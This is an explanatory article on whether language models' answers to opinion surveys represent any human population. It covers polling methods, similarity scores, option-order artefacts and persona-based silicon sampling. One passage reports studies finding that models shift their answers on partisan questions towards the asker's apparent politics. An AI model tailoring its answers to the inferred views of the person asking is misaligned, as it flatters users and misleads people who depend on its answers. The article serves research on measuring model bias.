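# Whether language models' answers to opinion polls represent any human population

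## How a model is polled and its answers are compared with people's

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Since about 2022, researchers have given these models public opinion poll questions on topics such as guns, religion and trust in scientists, and compared the models' answers with people's. They want to know whether the answers represent a country, a group within it, or no human population at all.

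Researchers study whose opinions models express partly because chatbots may influence their users. People consult chatbots on questions that have no correct answer, and almost any reply favours some view. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, point out that internet users, paid raters and developers all shape those replies, so it is hard to predict whose views they will reflect. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, worry that a model favouring some opinions could make people's beliefs more alike. Other researchers hope to replace or supplement human respondents with models. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, list the typical uses: estimating how opinion is divided, testing a questionnaire before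 fielding it, and studying groups that are hard to recruit.

### How a poll stands for a population

About 10,000 people can represent 260 million American adults because of how the pollster selects and counts them. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, draws home addresses at random from the postal service's master list and recruits one adult from each household. Nobody can volunteer, since volunteers would probably be more interested in politics than everyone else. This produces a probability sample, in which nearly every adult has a known chance of selection. Pew estimates that chance at roughly 1 in 26,000 for a typical survey (*Frequently Asked Questions*).

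Even a random sample can differ from the population, because some kinds of people respond less than others and Pew sometimes deliberately recruits extra members of small groups. Pew therefore gives each respondent a weight. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* explains that the weight starts from the person's chance of selection, and Pew then adjusts it until the weighted sample matches known figures for the population. If rural residents made up a tenth of a sample but a fifth of the country, each rural answer would count as two answers and every other answer as slightly less than one.

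Four surveys supply most of the human answers in this research:

- The American Trends Panel is Pew's standing panel of about 10,000 US adults. Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 questions from 15 of its surveys, fielded between 2017 and 2021, to build a dataset they named OpinionQA.
- Pew's Global Attitudes project polls national probability samples outside the United States, usually with at least 1,000 interviews per country, according to Pew Research Center's *International Surveys*.
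- The World Values Survey has put a standard questionnaire on religion, family, work and politics to almost 120 societies since 1981. Durmus and colleagues joined 353 of its questions to 2,203 from Global Attitudes to make GlobalOpinionQA.
- The American National Election Studies (ANES) has interviewed US citizens before and after every presidential election since 1948. Its 2024 study has 5,521 respondents, according to ANES (2025).

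Polls don't perfectly measure what people think. For instance, more Americans tell pollsters they voted than voting records show. A model that matched a poll exactly would reproduce that error too.

### Base models and feedback-tuned models

Developers first train a language model to continue text, most of it from the internet. This produces a base model. Given a survey question, a base model continues the text as similar pages do, so it might produce an answer or another question.

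Most developers then train the model further on judgements of its answers, which makes it a feedback-tuned model. Some have it copy replies that people wrote as demonstrations. Others use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the kind that raters prefer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adds a method it calls Constitutional AI, in which a short list of written principles guides part of the training. Feedback tuning matters to pollsters because it lets a fairly small set of raters and rule-writers shift the answers away from what the internet text would have produced. Santurkar and colleagues polled nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, some feedback-tuned and some not. Durmus and colleagues polled one feedback-tuned Anthropic model.

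### From option letters to an answer distribution

The usual method measures the probability a model assigns to each answer option, so the model doesn't need to write an answer. Santurkar and colleagues format each question as multiple choice with lettered options and end the prompt with "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter. They then look up the probability the model gives to each letter and ignore all other tokens. Because the model sees one question at a time, they first rewrote questions that relied on an earlier one and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer.

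Their example is a question about how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence. The numbers come from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation, whose prompt also told it to answer as a Democrat. The software reports natural logarithms of probabilities, so −0.6 means a probability of e^−0.6, or about 0.549. The last column gives invented figures for the public, which are used later.

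| Option | Log probability | Probability | Model's share | Invented public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | −0.6 | 0.549 | 55% | 35% |
| A fair amount | −0.8 | 0.449 | 45% | 25% |
| Not too much | −13.4 | 0.0000015 | 0% | 25% |
| Not at all | −14.8 | 0.0000004 | 0% | 15% |

The researchers remove the fifth option, "Refused", before computing the shares, because refusing has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". They record refusal separately, as the probability of its letter divided by the total for all five letters. The other four probabilities add up to 0.998, and dividing each by that total (renormalising) gives the model's answer distribution.

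The division changes almost nothing here, but it can change a lot when a model puts much of its probability on answers that aren't listed. Santurkar and colleagues checked how much probability their models put on the listed options, and counted an average of 30% or more as reasonable. If a model gave 15% to A, 15% to B and 70% to something off the list, the result would be an even split between A and B, and the 70% would be left out. Developers also return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so an option's letter can be missing from the output. In that case the researchers filled in an upper bound, which was the smaller of the leftover probability and the lowest probability returned.

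If someone ran the same prompt many times at the model's unaltered probabilities, about 55% of the lettered replies would be "a great deal", whereas the human figure of 35% means that 35% of people hold a view. The comparison treats variation in one model's answers as the same sort of quantity as disagreement within a population. Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023) acknowledges that these surveys were not designed for language models and that their validity for that purpose may be limited.

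Durmus and colleagues also read off the probabilities of the answer letters. Because a chat model tends to reply in sentences, they write the start of its reply for it, along the lines of "If I had to select an option, my answer would be (", so that a letter is the natural next token.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight other ways to get a closed answer out of a model. Some read token probabilities, some restrict the model to writing only a valid option (or a percentage for every option), and some let it write freely and classify the text afterwards. The software toolkit *QSTN* (2025) now offers all of these. Anyone who cannot see the probabilities can also ask the same question hundreds of times and count the answers.

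The method used to get an answer from the model affects how well it matches people's answers. Ahnert and colleagues generated 32 million simulated answers with ten models and checked them against four political surveys from the United States and Germany. Restricting the model to a valid option predicted individual votes better than reading the first token did, by 0.15 on a 0-to-1 accuracy score for the 2016 US election and by more than 0.2 for two German elections. It brought no reliable gain on Pew's attitude questions. Having the model state percentages worked best for matching the answer distributions of groups.

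They also varied the layout, using lettered or written-out options in normal or reversed order, and measured how far the answers agreed across versions, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the largest models, the first-token method scored 0.27 and the restricted method 0.74. These results come from models playing particular respondents, so they don't settle how best to read a model's default answers, which it gives with no person or group to imitate. But they suggest that first-token distributions, which the main 2023 results relied on, depend partly on the option letters and layout.

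### Two similarity scores

Once the model and the public each have an answer distribution, the researcher needs a number for how close the two are. OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share of answers moved times the number of steps moved. Santurkar and colleagues number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on. For a question with N options the largest possible distance is N − 1, when everyone on one side picks the first option and everyone on the other side picks the last. So the score for one question is

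similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and the score for a model is the average over all questions.

In the gun example, 55% of the model's answers are "a great deal", compared with 35% of the public's, so 20 points have to move past that option. The first two options together account for 100% of the model's answers and 60% of the public's, so 40 points have to move past "a fair amount". The first three account for 85% of the public's answers, so 15 points have to move past "not too much". The total is 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.75 steps. Dividing by 3 gives 0.25, so the similarity score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

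That score seems high for a model that assigns almost no probability to two options chosen by 40% of the public. Assigning 25% to each option would score 0.90 against the same public. A score means little without others to compare it with, so Santurkar and colleagues compare their models' scores with those between pairs of human groups, such as Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

GlobalOpinionQA uses 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. Call the two distributions P and Q and their average M. The distance is

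JS = √( ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M) )

where the sums run over the options. With logarithms to base 2 it goes from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no option. On the gun example it comes to 0.49, for a similarity of 0.51. The same answers and the same public give 0.75 on one scale and 0.51 on the other, so nobody should compare scores across the two datasets.

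The Jensen-Shannon distance also ignores the order of the answers. Suppose every human answered "a great deal", one model put all its probability on "a fair amount", and another put all of it on "not at all". Both models would score 0. The Wasserstein score would give the first model 0.67 and the second 0, which is why Santurkar and colleagues prefer it for survey scales. However, it requires numbering the options, which treats every step between them as the same size, and an answer like "neither good nor bad" needs special treatment (they place it at the midpoint of the others). The Jensen-Shannon distance is the sensible choice for questions whose options have no order, such as one in GlobalOpinionQA that asks which country the respondent would trust most to stop the killing of innocent people abroad, with France, Germany, China and others as options.

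### Four things "represent" can mean

The loosest claim is that a model's answers match a population's overall answers, question by question. The averages described above measure exactly this.

Matching each subgroup's answers is harder. A model whose answers split evenly on gun control might resemble the country but neither Democrats nor Republicans. Because the groups disagree, one fixed set of answers can't match them all. To match every group, the model has to answer differently for each one, which requires a persona prompt, text that tells it what kind of person to answer as.

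Even then, the model's answers to different questions may not be related in the way people's are. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model roughly matches the support for each of two policies but not the fact that people who back one tend to oppose the other. In an invented example, half a country backs only policy X and the other half backs only policy Y. If simulated people answer the two questions independently, half will still back each policy, but a quarter will back both. Williams and colleagues test for this by taking each demographic group's average answer to every question, working out which questions' averages rise and fall together across groups, and comparing the pattern with the human one.

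The strictest standard requires the simulated population to include respondents like the real ones. Kumagae and Kaneko treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measure the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one. They take the 95th percentile of these distances and divide it by the same figure computed among real respondents. A second human sample scores about 1, and higher values mean some real people have no close simulated counterpart.

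They also showed that a correlation test can miss this. They made up respondents for each demographic group by drawing each answer independently from the group's real answer shares. On World Values Survey questions, the made-up respondents scored 0.994 on the measure of Williams and colleagues, compared with 0.995 for two halves of the human sample against each other. The made-up respondents' distance ratio was 1.158. The correlation measure uses group averages, which do not change when answers are shuffled among the members of a group.

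Default answers can represent a population only in the two looser senses, because they give one distribution per question and have no individual respondents. Persona answers could represent one in all four senses. Default answers show whose views the model gives when the user specifies nobody, while persona answers show how well it imitates a specified person or group. A model might imitate a retired conservative well even if its default answers resemble those of young liberals or match no group at all.

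## Whose opinions the default answers resemble

Two studies from 2023 gave the first broad answers. On OpinionQA, every American demographic group resembled the American public more closely than any model did. On GlobalOpinionQA, an Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. According to a later study, such results depend more on the human groups than on the models, because a model with no leaning will seem to match whichever groups are most evenly divided. This explains the results of 2023 base models well, but those of 2025 and 2026 chat models poorly.

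### OpinionQA: nine models and 60 American groups

Santurkar and colleagues compared each model with the US public as a whole and with 60 groups defined by traits such as age, income, religion and party. Even the least typical group was closer to the overall public than any of the nine models. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. OpenAI's feedback-tuned text-davinci-003 matched the public less closely than davinci, an older OpenAI base model.

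The base models' answers came closest to those of people with low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-tuned models came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. Santurkar and colleagues note that these groups resemble the raters OpenAI used, who were mostly young and college-educated and included almost nobody over 65. AI21's feedback-tuned model stayed close to the base-model pattern, so feedback tuning doesn't always cause the liberal shift. Every model was a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services.

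Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while members of real groups disagree even on their group's signature issues. To see whose views the model's answers resembled, the researchers adjusted each group's answer distribution until nearly all of it fell on the group's most common answer. Text-davinci-003 matched the adjusted distributions for liberals and moderates well. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Comparing only the most common answers would suggest that the model represents Democrats, but its answers leave out Democrats who disagree with their party's majority.

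Naming a group in the prompt made the models' answers only modestly more like that group's. Santurkar and colleagues tested this with 22 groups on 500 questions where those groups often disagree. They supplied the group's identity as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, or as an instruction to pretend, and for each question they kept whichever format worked best, which favours the models. Most models moved closer to the named group, but by similar amounts for all groups, so they still matched the groups they had matched worst by default less well than the others.

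The best-matched group also changed with the topic. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 gave liberal-leaning answers overall, but their answers on topics such as religion were closer to those of conservatives. The label "liberal" therefore describes a model's average over topics, which depends on the questions the pollster asked.

### GlobalOpinionQA: one model and three kinds of prompt

Durmus and colleagues put their 2,556 questions to one Anthropic model under three conditions. In the default condition, they asked each question as written. In the second, they added "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?", naming each of six countries in turn. In the third, the model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations.

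The default answers most resembled those of the countries listed above. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because the model learned mostly from English text and from North American raters. They were surprised to find that varying the amount of feedback training had no strong effect on which countries the model resembled.

A model's answers can be close to a country's on average and still differ widely on single questions. One item asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The model was far from the United States on this question, although the United States was among its closest matches overall.

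When the prompt named a country, the model's answers usually became most similar to those of people in that country, but they could also be far off. By default, the model gave 0.8% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and mostly answered that it depends on the situation. Asked how someone from Russia would respond, it gave 73.9% to "unacceptable" and 0.5% to "acceptable", while about 31% and 42.1% of Russians chose those answers. Its written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity, but Americans chose "unacceptable" at about the same rate as Russians, so the survey doesn't support the national difference the model described.

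Translating the questions changed the model's answers less. When the questions were in Russian, its answers were still closer to those of the United States, Canada and some European countries than to Russia's.

### Why an undecided model seems to match some groups

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested OpinionQA's method in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks about facts such as sex, income and health insurance. As in OpinionQA, they measured the models' answers by the next-token probabilities of the option letters. They then compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

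The base models' answers depended little on what the questions asked. Americans divide almost evenly when asked their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. But each base model spread its probability about as widely on one question as on the other. The letters labelling the options affected the answers much more clearly, and all 43 models favoured the option labelled A.

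A model's preference for the label A can look like an opinion. Suppose a model puts 90% probability on A whatever A stands for. It will seem firmly in favour when A is "yes" and firmly against when A is "no". Averaged over the two orders, its answers split 50/50, because it has no preference between yes and no.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all possible orders of the options, or over a large sample of orders when there were too many to run. The base models' averaged answers were close to uniform on every question. Feedback-tuned models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still generally more evenly spread than the census answers. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census, but they were nearer to it than to a uniform split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

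Uniform answers are a problem for the similarity score because they match some groups much better than others. For example, suppose one invented group splits 30/25/25/20% on a four-option question and another splits 70/20/5/5%. Turning a uniform distribution into the first group's answers means moving 5 percentage points past each of the first three options. This totals 0.15 steps, so the OpinionQA score is 1 − 0.15/3 = 0.95. Matching the second group means moving 45, 40 and 20 points past those options, which totals 1.05 steps and gives a score of 0.65.

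| Model with no view on the question | Score with the 30/25/25/20 group | Score with the 70/20/5/5 group |
|---|---|---|
| Puts 25% on each option | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Always picks A, options in survey order | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Always picks A, options shuffled (average) | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Each of these models seems to represent one group better than the other, even though content doesn't affect its answers. The model in the second row seems to share the lopsided group's opinion only because that group's favourite answer comes first.

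Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then repeated the analysis on the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Again, the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models seemed to match it, especially after averaging over option orders. On the Pew questions, the income, ideology and religion groups with the most even answers were low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that the base models tested in OpinionQA had matched best. Among age and marital groups, people over 65 and widowed people had the least even answers, and every model had matched them poorly. The evenness of a group's answers can therefore explain the 2023 results for base models without a theory about who writes the text on the internet.

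Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their analysis with the options shuffled. Scores fell slightly, but the ranking of the models and the groups they matched stayed largely the same, so it is unlikely that the survey's own option order produced the pattern. But they used only one random order per question. The last row of the table also shows that a model answering by letter alone would still score slightly better with the more evenly divided group after shuffling, so their test is weaker evidence against the uniform explanation than against the order explanation.

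The census questions also ask for facts about the respondent, such as income and whether they have given birth, rather than opinions. A model that hasn't been told whom to answer for has no such facts to report, so an even spread of answers is reasonable. We can infer little from GPT-4's census answers about how it would answer a question on gun control. The rerun on the Pew and global surveys partly meets this objection, because those questions ask for opinions.

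The uniform explanation also fits large feedback-tuned models less well. On the Pew questions in their original order, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, the models trained with the most computing power, did not follow the pattern of more even answers going with higher scores. Uniform answers would be closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes, but OpinionQA found that OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberals and the wealthy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that order and letter effects could have caused that shift. The shuffling test is evidence against this, but it used only one shuffle, so it isn't conclusive.

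### Repeats on models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models' answers still resemble Democrats' more than Republicans'. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,540 of the Pew questions. Each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divide the parties most. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) uses the original first-token method and reports scores for GPT-4.1 of 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans.

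Törnberg and Schimmel also ran an experiment that bears on the uniform explanation. On the 500 most partisan questions, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time. This fell to 14–43% when the prompt began by saying that the asker was a conservative Republican, rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and barely changed when the asker claimed to be a university researcher. The options and the human answers stayed the same, so a model that answered evenly, or by letter, would have kept the same scores. These models must therefore be responding to the political content of the options. The Democratic lean appears under several kinds of prompt, but its size and direction depend on who seems to be asking.

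Order effects seem to have shrunk in many current chat models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) put each question to recent models 33 times, 12 of them with the options reversed. In 82.7% of model-question pairs, the answer was the same all 33 times. Listing an option first raised its share by only about 2 points. GPT-5-mini was an exception, with order effects of up to 23 points in some follow-up questions. The paper's questions asked for verdicts and may not behave like poll items, so anyone polling a model still has reason to vary the order. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, treats reordering the options as the only workable remedy when a developer provides a model's text output but not its probabilities.

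Showing no options also avoids order effects. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models and their tuned versions answer 59 Pew questions on economics in free text, as if in an interview. They used a second model to sort the replies into Pew's categories, then compared the results with the answers of the general public and of six groups named in the prompt. The base models' average error was 0.42–0.46 on a Wasserstein measure, compared with 0.57–0.70 for the tuned versions and 0.58 for answers spread evenly across the categories.

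This supports the OpinionQA finding that tuning moves answers away from the public's. It also suggests that the near-uniform answers of the older base models came partly from the multiple-choice format, since these base models beat the uniform split in 20 of 21 comparisons. But on a measure that ignores the order of the options, and so gives no credit for near misses, they beat it in only 11 of 21.

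The social pattern that OpinionQA found for tuned models also appears in Europe. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The models' answers were closer to those of richer people, more educated people and people in more Western parts of Europe. A respondent's country alone explained about as much of the variation in scores as 15 social traits together.

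Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times and used each model's most common answer. Depending on the model, only 5–25% of the replies differed from that answer, so current models still give mostly one answer, much as text-davinci-003 did. A weakness of their score is that a model that kept to the middle of the scale would seem close to any group that avoids the extremes.

A model's answers can resemble opinion in the United States and in another country almost equally. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models, including GPT-5, to state a percentage for each option on 144 World Values Survey questions. DeepSeek-R1's alignment score was 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.786 with Egypt and 0.788 with Myanmar.

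Liu and colleagues also scored each country against the average answers of all the countries, a check that the 2023 studies lacked. The United States was about as close to DeepSeek-R1 as to that average. Chile was closer to the average than to DeepSeek-R1, so its high score against the model came largely from having typical opinions. Some developed countries were closer to the model than to the average, but most countries, especially developing ones, were closer to the average.

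Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found that the newest models' answers can be far from those of most countries when the prompt doesn't name a country. They asked four models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash) how "a population of adults" would answer ten World Values Survey items. They plotted the answers on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. The models' answers were on average 0.49–0.62 units from the real positions of 40 countries. Guessing the centre of the map every time would have been more accurate, since it is about 0.40 units from the average country. When the prompt named the country, the distance fell to 0.15–0.24.

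Resembling Americans in polls doesn't make language models agree with the American government. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026), four models voted on 5,555 United Nations resolutions. All four, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, took positions further from those of the United States than from those of any other permanent member of the Security Council. They often supported broadly worded humanitarian and arms-control resolutions that the United States had voted against.

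Recent studies disagree about whether translating the question helps. Liu and colleagues found that using a country's language raised the score in over 82% of 240 comparisons. With no country named, asking in Chinese raised the average score with China from 0.812 to 0.837. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit on 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages. The table shows how far each kind of prompt moved the models' answers towards the matching human answers, compared with asking in English and naming no country. The starting distances were about 0.31–0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the models' answers moved away.

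| Model | Translated question only | Told to answer as a person from the country | Asked to predict such a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues gave the models five worked examples and had them estimate how a population's answers divide, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues had the models answer the question themselves. Models may also react differently to language. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4. Writing in the user's native language moved Claude towards collectivist values and Gemini away from them. Stating the user's country had a large effect on all three.

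## Whether a model can answer as a given group of people

In OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, naming a group or country in the prompt moved a model's answers only part of the way towards that group's answers, but those prompts contained little information. Silicon sampling uses more detailed prompts. Researchers give the model the age, income, party and other traits of a real survey respondent, ask it to answer as that person, and repeat this for everyone in the survey.

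The resulting silicon samples often come close to a population's overall averages. But they usually understate how much people vary, exaggerate the differences between groups, and predict individuals' answers no better than simple statistical methods. Models tested in 2026 still have these faults, though stronger models and more detailed personas reduce some of them.

### Silicon sampling and algorithmic fidelity

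Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, proposed silicon sampling because the people who write on the internet aren't a cross-section of the public. Let V be a vote, or any other answer, and B a person's background. The share of the population that gives answer V is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) P(B)

where P(B) is the share of people with background B, P(V | B) is the share of those people who give answer V, and the sum runs over all backgrounds. Internet text has the wrong mix of backgrounds, P(B). Argyle and colleagues replace it with the mix in a representative survey such as ANES, by taking their personas from its respondents.

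Suppose 70% of young people and 40% of old people support a policy, and the population is half young and half old, so true support is 55%. If young people wrote 80% of the training text, a model that reproduced the text would give 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. Using equal numbers of young and old personas brings the estimate back to 55%. But if the model supports the policy only 20% of the time when it answers as an old person, the estimate falls to 45%. Silicon sampling corrects the mix of people in the sample but assumes that the model has P(V | B) right.

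Algorithmic fidelity is Argyle and colleagues' term for how well a model, given a persona, reproduces the patterns of ideas and attitudes in the matching human group. They set four criteria:

- **Social science Turing test:** people can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
- **Backward continuity:** people who read the answers can infer key parts of the persona.
- **Forward continuity:** the answers follow naturally from the persona prompt in form, tone and content.
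- **Pattern correspondence:** ideas, backgrounds and behaviour go together in the answers as they do in human data.

"Out of One, Many" sets no numerical threshold for fidelity. It calls for repeated evidence across data sources, measures and groups, and says that researchers must check fidelity for the particular topic and groups they want to study.

### Three studies with GPT-3

Argyle and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, in three studies. The first used a survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. GPT-3 was given the same people's backgrounds and wrote its own lists, and 2,873 judges read both kinds without knowing the source. They thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They also guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with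 33% by chance. This is an easy form of the Turing test, because four words offer few clues about who wrote them.

The second study used GPT-3 to predict votes. Each persona listed up to ten facts about one ANES respondent, including party, ideology and church attendance. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Individual votes matched | Votes of pure independents matched |
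|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it couldn't have contained the 2020 result. But the personas stated each person's party, which usually predicts their vote. GPT-3 matched the 2020 votes of 97% of strong partisans but did little better than chance for independents. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find independents especially hard to predict.

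In the third study, GPT-3 received a person's real answers to eleven ANES questions in its prompt and supplied the twelfth. Cramér's V measured how strongly each pair of answers was related, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one answer determines the other). GPT-3's values differed from the human ones by only −0.026 on average, and pairs that were weakly related among people were also weakly related in GPT-3's answers. This is good evidence that the model can fit one answer to a real person's other answers, but weaker evidence about respondents whose answers all come from a model, because eleven of the twelve answers here were human.

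### Right averages and too little variation

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, examined statistics that social scientists commonly draw from surveys. They gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the backgrounds of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020, and collected 30 simulated answers for each. The questions asked how warmly the person felt towards groups such as Muslims, conservatives and the Democratic Party, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

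The overall averages were fairly close to the human ones, and the groups ranked in nearly the same order of popularity. But the simulated answers varied far less than people's, especially about racial and religious groups. The averages within parties were also too extreme, often by 10–20 points. For example, simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did.

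Bisbee and colleagues then ran regressions to estimate how much warmth changes with one trait, such as education, when the other traits stay the same. Of the coefficients estimated from simulated answers, 48% differed significantly from the human ones. Of these, 32% had the opposite sign, so a trait that went with warmer feelings among people went with colder feelings in the simulation, or vice versa. The coefficients for ideology and party matched the human ones best.

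The narrow spread also makes a silicon sample a poor guide to how many people a survey needs. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a researcher would need to interview to detect whether Americans' preference for their own party over the other had grown since 2012. The required number is roughly proportional to the square of the ratio of spread to change. In the human data, the change was 7.8 points and the spread (standard deviation) was 31.4, so a study would need 129 people for an 80% chance of detecting the change. In the simulated data, the change was 12.5 and the spread 16.1, so a researcher relying on them would interview only 16 people, probably too few to detect the real change.

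The results also depended on when the researchers ran the prompt. They ran one prompt in April 2023 and again in July, after OpenAI had updated the model. On average, a score of 0 in April became about 19 in July, and a score of 100 became about 94. A rerun in June, before the update, gave answers much closer to those from April. Nobody outside OpenAI could say what had changed, and OpenAI planned to withdraw the older version in September, which would make it impossible to repeat the original analysis.

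These results don't directly contradict the GPT-3 studies. Argyle and colleagues mostly compared vote totals and pairs of answers, and they used a base model. GPT-3.5 was feedback-tuned, and tuning tends to concentrate a model's answers on one option, as OpinionQA found. That may explain part of the lost variation, but most models researchers now use for silicon sampling are feedback-tuned too.

### Combinations of answers that few people give

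A silicon sample can match a group's totals on every question and still combine answers in ways that real people don't, as in the earlier example of two policies. The problem gets worse with more questions. Suppose half of a group answers yes to 100 questions and the other half answers no to all of them. If each simulated answer is drawn separately, with a 50% chance of yes, the totals will match. But nearly all the simulated respondents will say yes to about 50 questions, which nobody in the real group does.

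Kumagae and Kaneko call their distance ratio, which detects such failures, the respondent coverage gap. Higher scores are worse. They tested six models on US respondents to the World Values Survey and ANES. For each of several hundred groups, such as women in their thirties, a model simulated 100 respondents, who each answered 100 questions. The prompt included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. They compared the models with three statistical methods that don't use a language model. The first draws each answer independently from the group's real totals, as in the example above. The second sorts people into two types with different answer shares. The third, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how strongly the answers to each pair of questions are correlated.

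| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Two-type model | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.28 |

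Kumagae and Kaneko gave the statistical methods an advantage by fitting them to the same human answers the methods then had to reproduce. When the researchers fitted them to other members of each group instead, every language model still did worse, except that Llama tied with independent draws on ANES. Even then, only the statistical methods had human answers to learn from. Comparing the models with a second human sample avoids this problem, and every model falls short there too.

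Wrong totals cause part of the gap. When the researchers adjusted each model's answers to match the human totals, all six did better than independent draws but still worse than the copula. Scores improved only slowly as the models produced more respondents. The three models tested with 10,000 respondents per group, instead of 100, still scored 1.09–1.13 on the World Values Survey.

Stronger models narrowed the gap in three of four comparisons. On a smaller set of groups, GPT-5.4 scored 1.20 on the World Values Survey, compared with 1.27 for GPT-5.4 nano, and 1.26 on ANES, compared with 1.39. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.25 on ANES, better than Flash-Lite's 1.36, but was slightly worse than Flash-Lite on the World Values Survey. Both stronger models narrowly beat independent draws on ANES, but neither beat the copula on either survey. Their respondents also clustered more tightly around typical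 people than the smaller models' respondents did, so the stronger models still left out people with unusual combinations of views.

### How much of the persona the models use

Persona prompts often include many facts, but one or two of them may account for most of the match with real answers. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, simulated answers to 42 European Social Survey questions in 30 countries and, for each question, correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones. With only gender, age and birth year in the persona, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone did just as well. A profile of 20 facts, including the country, gave 0.44.

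Averaging the real answers of a country's neighbours, without using a model, gave a correlation of 0.55. The typical error in estimating actual levels of opinion was about 6% of the scale's length, compared with 18% for the model. This method requires survey data from the neighbours, which usually exist in Europe.

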